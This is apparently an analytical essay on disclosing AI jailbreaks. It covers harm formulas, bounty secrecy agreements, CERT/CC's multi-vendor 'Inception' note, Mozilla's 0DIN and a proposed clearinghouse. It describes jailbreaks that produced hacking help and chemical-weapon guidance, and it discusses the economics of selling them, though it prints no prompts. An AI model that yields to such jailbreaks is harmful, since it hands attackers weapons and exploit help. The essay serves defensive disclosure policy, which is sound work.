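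Universality is a better measure of how much a jailbreak helps novices than of how much it helps experts. A novice building a weapon needs help with nearly every step. But an experienced hacker can do most of an attack alone, so one narrow jailbreak could be enough if it helps with the hardest part, such as finding a flaw that nobody else knows about.

In hacking, the answer itself can also be reusable:

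harm = dangerous answers obtained × times each answer can be used × damage per use

Suppose a universal jailbreak gives a novice 20 answers, all of which go into one attack on one company. A narrow jailbreak gives an expert a single working exploit for a common program, and the expert uses it against 10,000 unpatched computers. The narrow jailbreak does far more damage, although it failed every test of breadth. The exploit stops working as owners update their software, but this can take months, as the slow delivery of fixes to Pixel phones showed. Anthropic's draft lets reviewers raise the rating for one very dangerous answer, so in effect a narrow jailbreak can be considered critical.

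None of this shows that the recall was justified. Its benefit can be written in a similar way:

harm avoided = days offline × successful uses per day × extra harm per use

"Extra" means beyond what the attacker could have done with the next best model. On the public evidence, the last two terms were small, because Amazon had not published the technique and weaker models could match everything the technique was known to have produced. On that basis, a recall that disrupted hundreds of millions of people for almost three weeks looks disproportionate. It would look more proportionate if officials had good evidence that a hostile group was using the jailbreak, or that it worked on harder targets, but they have not published any.

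The extra harm from any jailbreak of Fable 5 has probably fallen since June. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download and no government can recall, did about as well as Mythos 5 in AISI's hacking tests. An attacker who has that model now gains much less from jailbreaking Fable 5.

CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency maintain a permanent process for such incidents. They would reproduce a reported jailbreak, try variants of it, and test it on other companies' models before choosing a response, which could range from a patch to identity checks to a shutdown. Trying variants would have shown whether Amazon's technique produced anything that weaker models could not, which was the main point in dispute. This might have taken a few days, during which security-related requests could have been restricted.

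## Reporting a jailbreak that affects several companies

In July 2026, a jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator said he had a technique that worked on all the leading models. He is known for posting jailbreaks publicly, but said he would withhold this one while the companies learned of it. No company or outside tester seems to have confirmed the claim, and nobody has announced a fix.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but that doesn't refute Pliny, because FAR.AI mostly combined public techniques and his may have been new. On 3 August, AI Frontiers mentioned a universal jailbreak that had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so FAR.AI evidently missed at least one. The team led by Davies has broken every frontier model it tested, so Pliny could plausibly break each leading model, though it would be more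 surprising if one technique broke them all.

A jailbreak like this is hard to get rid of because every affected company has to fix it:

lifetime = longest of (days until a company learns of it + days the company takes to fix it)

Suppose two companies hear of a jailbreak on the first day and fix it within a week, while a third hears of it after 90 days and takes ten more days to fix it. Attackers can use the jailbreak against at least one company for 100 days, instead of the ten days they would have had if all three had heard on the first day.

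### The finder's choices

Someone who finds a jailbreak can report it, publish it, sell it or keep it. Reporting it reveals the technique to very few people and may end its use at the company that receives the report. The finder takes some risk, because trying to get harmful answers breaks the companies' usage rules, and the legal protection that companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks.

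Publishing a jailbreak informs every affected company at once, but it also informs attackers, who can use the technique until the slowest company has fixed it. Some people publish to get attention, and others because a company has ignored or threatened them.

A buyer, by contrast, has good reason to keep the technique secret. Many people may still use it, because the buyer can build it into a product that hides the prompt from customers. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, describes a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models.

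Someone who finds a jailbreak and tells nobody doesn't help it spread, but the affected companies don't learn of the weakness, and someone less scrupulous may find it later.

Selling a jailbreak probably earns more than reporting it, at least for a finder willing to break the law. Anthropic's top bounty of $35,000 works out to at most about $60 an hour if finding a universal jailbreak takes over 580 hours, as tests of its latest classifiers suggest. The shop in the earlier example, with 200 customers paying $60 a month, would take in more than $35,000 in three months, before model fees. That assumes the jailbreak lasts that long or is easy to replace. According to AI Frontiers, Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

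### Bounties and secrecy agreements

Participants in Anthropic's bounty must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one the company has already resolved. Anthropic may indefinitely store, share and publish what they submit, and it uses an internal grading scheme to decide what to pay.

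Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because the list of forbidden questions and the exact prompt of a jailbreak that still works would both be useful to an attacker. It is harder to see why a participant should never be allowed to describe, even in general terms, a problem that Anthropic has fixed.

The agreement is especially a problem for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and FAR.AI's Gleave argue in AI Frontiers that participants who report a jailbreak to one company can't be sure they're allowed to warn another. The agreement doesn't stop Anthropic from passing on a warning itself, and the Frontier Model Forum has arranged for members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share such information. But outsiders can't tell how often the companies share it.

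OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March but excluded jailbreaks from it. The company may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear, separate fix. It also runs occasional private bounties for particular harms, such as biological risks, which researchers can apply to join. AI Frontiers quotes terms that require participants in these private bounties to keep all their prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential.

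These terms seem to put some people off. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially without a guarantee of payment. Commenters on the technology forum Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5. One said the subject suited them but the agreement was "a lot to ask". But these comments can't show how many capable people stay away.

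After the recall of Fable 5, Anthropic set up a much more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that let people use that model for hacking. Anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing. Anthropic apparently did not relax the strict clause in its biology bounty to match, since AI Frontiers was still quoting that clause in August.

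Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the government's pressure over Fable 5 explains the difference better than the severity of the risks. They may be right, but there is also a reasonable case for treating the two subjects differently. If a hacking jailbreak leaks, software owners can still fix the flaws it helps people find, but nobody can fix the human body in the same way if accurate instructions for a biological weapon get out.

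### Google, xAI and Mozilla's 0DIN

Google excludes jailbreaks from its programme for reporting flaws, arguing that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It directs people to the reporting tools inside its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried for AI Frontiers. One was a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe answers, and they received no acknowledgement after using it. The other was a legal form with a question about why the content was unlawful in the user's country. Both tools are for reporting a single answer, so neither has a suitable place to describe a technique that produces hundreds of unsafe answers.

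Google's argument is much stronger for jailbreaks in general than for any particular one. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to all jailbreaks, but Peng and colleagues blocked nearly all uses of known techniques after seeing one example of each. A company can start working on long-term defenses while still accepting reports that would let it block a particular technique within a week.

xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, also excludes model behaviour from its bounty, and gives an email address for such reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. xAI could have fixed the problem without writing back, so its silence doesn't prove that it did nothing. But it leaves the finder unable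 to tell whether it is safe to publish.

AI Frontiers suggests that companies may ignore reports because they fear lawsuits. Legal scholars have warned that a record of known dangers could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Fear of lawsuits is a possible explanation, but a company with too few people reading reports would also fail to respond. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal strategy if the sender keeps a copy, since a company that received a warning and did nothing may look worse in court than one that tried to fix the problem.

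xAI has also been slow with another type of flaw. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a method of stealing data from Grok's users still worked in August, though xAI had known about it since June. That flaw was not a jailbreak, and two cases are not enough to judge a company's usual speed.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, runs a bounty programme called 0DIN that accepts reports about many companies' models. 0DIN pays finders, scores the severity of their jailbreaks and coordinates disclosure with the companies. Its online summary lists 31 public disclosures, and the titles of 28 describe a jailbreak of multiple models. A typical entry, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Technical Field Guide" Tactic*, lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, DeepSeek and Meta.

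This is some evidence that transfer is common, though 0DIN may prefer to publish jailbreaks that affect many models. The programme comes closest to letting a finder reach every affected company with one report. 0DIN also sells a scanner and a feed of new threats, which help businesses protect themselves but give it a commercial interest in making jailbreaks look numerous and serious.

| Channel | Who can report a jailbreak | Payment | Secrecy |
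|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Indefinite, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, hacking (Fable 5) | Anyone | None | Until finder and company agree on timing |
| OpenAI, private bounties | Accepted applicants, when a bounty is open | Yes | All findings |
| Google, in-product tools | Any user | None | None |
| xAI, email address | Anyone | None | None |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Outside researchers | Yes | Coordinated, with public disclosures |

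### How software companies handle a shared flaw

Software companies have dealt with shared flaws for decades, because many products contain the same code. Someone who finds such a flaw can report it once, to a coordinator, who identifies the affected companies, tells them about it and sets a publication date. Until then, the finder and the companies keep the flaw secret, under what is called an embargo, while the companies prepare fixes. The coordinator then publishes a notice, even if some companies have not finished.

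The deadline protects the finder as well as the public. A company can ask for time, traditionally up to a few months, but it can't suppress the report. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures this way since 1988.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has already tried the same process with jailbreaks. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost the same wording on several companies' products. One, which its finder named "Inception", affected eight products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The other affected all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but warned that their reach across the industry made misuse more likely.

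CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which then offered Grok, on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days' notice, Meta had 38 and X had only 17. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, is not on the list of companies notified.

It is unclear how much this achieved. According to the note, companies supplied statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak and promised to keep improving its protections, but did not report a specific fix. The note lists DeepSeek as unaffected by "Inception", although its description includes DeepSeek among the affected services. It lists the status of the other six companies as "unknown".

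"Inception" may have kept working long after the embargo ended. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a security researcher's claim that it still worked on Claude. In July, he and colleagues from the CERT team had described seven jailbreaks, two of which affected Claude. He says Anthropic marked both as resolved, but the same prompts worked when he tried "Inception" again a few days before the company's stock market listing in November. He also says Anthropic did not answer his messages.

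If this is the technique in the 2025 note, it was working on Claude 20 months after CERT/CC first notified Anthropic. The evidence is thin because it comes from one researcher, reported by a Greek news site under the byline "newsbot". "Resolved" could also mean that Anthropic fixed the jailbreak on one model and missed another, or that it decided the answers were too harmless to matter. Instructions for a petrol bomb, one of the researcher's examples, are easy to find elsewhere. An outsider can't tell which happened, but a coordinator could require companies to explain what they mean by "resolved" and check that explanation by testing.

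### Proposals for a clearinghouse

In AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would take reports all year, grade them with a rubric that all the developers helped write, and ask outside specialists to check the most dangerous answers. It would then notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, under an embargo. Afterwards, the finder could publish and would receive a bounty funded by the developers. The clearinghouse could also host shared data for training classifiers, so that a company with weak safeguards wouldn't have to start from nothing.

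They would like developers to make some changes before the clearinghouse exists. Secrecy agreements would still cover exact prompts and harmful answers, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline, and could warn governments and other companies at any time. Developers would publish their grading rules and let finders appeal to an independent expert. These changes seem worth making even if nobody builds the clearinghouse. Allowing finders to warn other companies is probably the most urgent, since it requires almost nothing from a developer and directly shortens the life of a transferable jailbreak.

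In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released FLARE-AI, open-source software that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. This should help people who don't know whom to contact, but it doesn't make the companies respond. Getting responses was the weaker part of the process in 2025, when CERT/CC reached seven companies and published a statement from only one. AI Frontiers acknowledges that the project is at an early stage and depends on the developers' cooperation.

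A clearinghouse would also create new risks. Its files would be a target for thieves because they would contain working jailbreaks for many companies' models. Each additional recipient could also leak a report. If eight companies each had an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of leaking a jailbreak during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15%. The clearinghouse could lower this risk by sending each company only the examples it needs to reproduce the problem on its own model. But if the same prompt works on every company's model, each recipient would still learn how to attack the others' models.

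The proposal also includes identity checks on finders. These would help keep criminals out, but jailbreakers who work under a pseudonym, like Pliny, might refuse them. An alternative would be to accept anonymous reports and require identification only for payment or for access to other people's findings.

### Whether an embargo suits jailbreaks

An embargo works best when the companies can finish a fix before it ends. But a jailbreak fix is rarely complete, and some companies need much longer than others. A company that already has a good classifier for chemical weapons might add a new technique to its training data in days, while one without a classifier would have to build it first and might need about a year to refine it, by Gleave's estimate. A deadline that suits the first company would leave the second exposed.

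Makers of open-weight models can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, however long they are given before a jailbreak is published. If the jailbreak also works on those copies, publishing it gives attackers a technique they can use even after every hosted service has blocked it.

Publishing after a successful fix is safer for a hosted model than for ordinary software, because users don't have to install an update. But the lack of an update to install also removes one of the main reasons for publishing software flaws, which is to tell customers that they need to update. The remaining reasons for publishing a jailbreak are to put pressure on companies that haven't acted, help other developers and researchers learn from it, and let customers compare the companies.

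A finder could achieve most of this without publishing the prompt. They could name the affected models and the kinds of harm, say how many days each company took, and give the exact prompt only to people who build safeguards. The 2025 note took a middle course by describing the two techniques in general terms. Some readers could probably reconstruct a jailbreak from a description like that, so it might be better to publish even less when the jailbreak involves weapons.

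The hardest decision comes when the embargo ends and a company still hasn't fixed the jailbreak. Publishing will increase the number of attackers who know the technique, but may also embarrass the company into acting. Publication reduces total misuse if

uses per day after publication × days until the fix < uses per day in secret × days the secret would otherwise last

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 attackers have found the technique independently, each uses it once a day, and the company would take 200 more days to fix it without publication. That amounts to 4,000 harmful uses. If publication raises harmful uses to 500 a day, the company has to fix the jailbreak in less than eight days for publication to reduce that total. A fix in five days would cut it to 2,500, while a fix in 30 days would raise it to 15,000.

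Nobody knows how many people are secretly using a jailbreak, so finders have to guess. Publishing is easier to justify if the technique is easy to discover, because many attackers probably have it already, and if the company has fixed public jailbreaks quickly in the past. It is harder to justify for jailbreaks that help with weapons, where one more capable user could matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. In those cases, the clearinghouse could keep the technique private and tell governments and large customers that the company missed its deadline. The prospect of losing a government contract might persuade the company more than bad publicity would.

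### What published figures would reveal

AI Frontiers calls for the clearinghouse to publish how many jailbreaks people report for each model, how severe they are and how long companies take to fix them. For the cost model, repair times would be a better basis for estimating a jailbreak's lifetime than forum members' complaints and researchers' tests of old prompts.

The figures would need careful definitions, because a company that receives ten reports, fixes six in five days each and leaves four unfixed after 100 days could truthfully report an average repair time of five days. The share of jailbreaks that still work after 30 days, including those nobody has fixed, would be more informative. Someone outside the company should also repeat the original prompts and some variants before a jailbreak is counted as fixed, and test them again on each new model. The dispute over "Inception" would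 be easy to settle if CERT/CC had published such tests.

By itself, the number of jailbreak reports a company receives is a poor measure of its security. A company that pays well for reports and responds to them will receive more than one that ignores them, even if its models are harder to break. Comparing companies would require a measure of testers' effort, such as the hours they spent on each model.

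A clearinghouse could also count how often different people report the same jailbreak, which a single company can do only for its own products. Ecologists use similar counts to estimate the size of an animal population: they catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For jailbreaks, the estimate would be

total jailbreaks ≈ (number found by group A × number found by group B) ÷ number found by both

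If one group of testers found 40 distinct techniques and another found 30, with 12 in common, the estimated total would be about 100, including techniques neither group found. With only one in common, it would be about 1,200. Both estimates are probably too low, because both groups will tend to find the easier jailbreaks first. The method also requires the groups to work independently and agree on when two prompts count as the same technique.

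If there were a large overlap between the jailbreaks testers report and those attackers are likely to find, patching the reported ones would remove a fair share of what attackers could use. A reported jailbreak also wouldn't stay secret for long, so embargoes should be short. If there were hardly any overlap, a company could patch every report it received and barely reduce the supply, so it would do better to spend the effort on broad defences.
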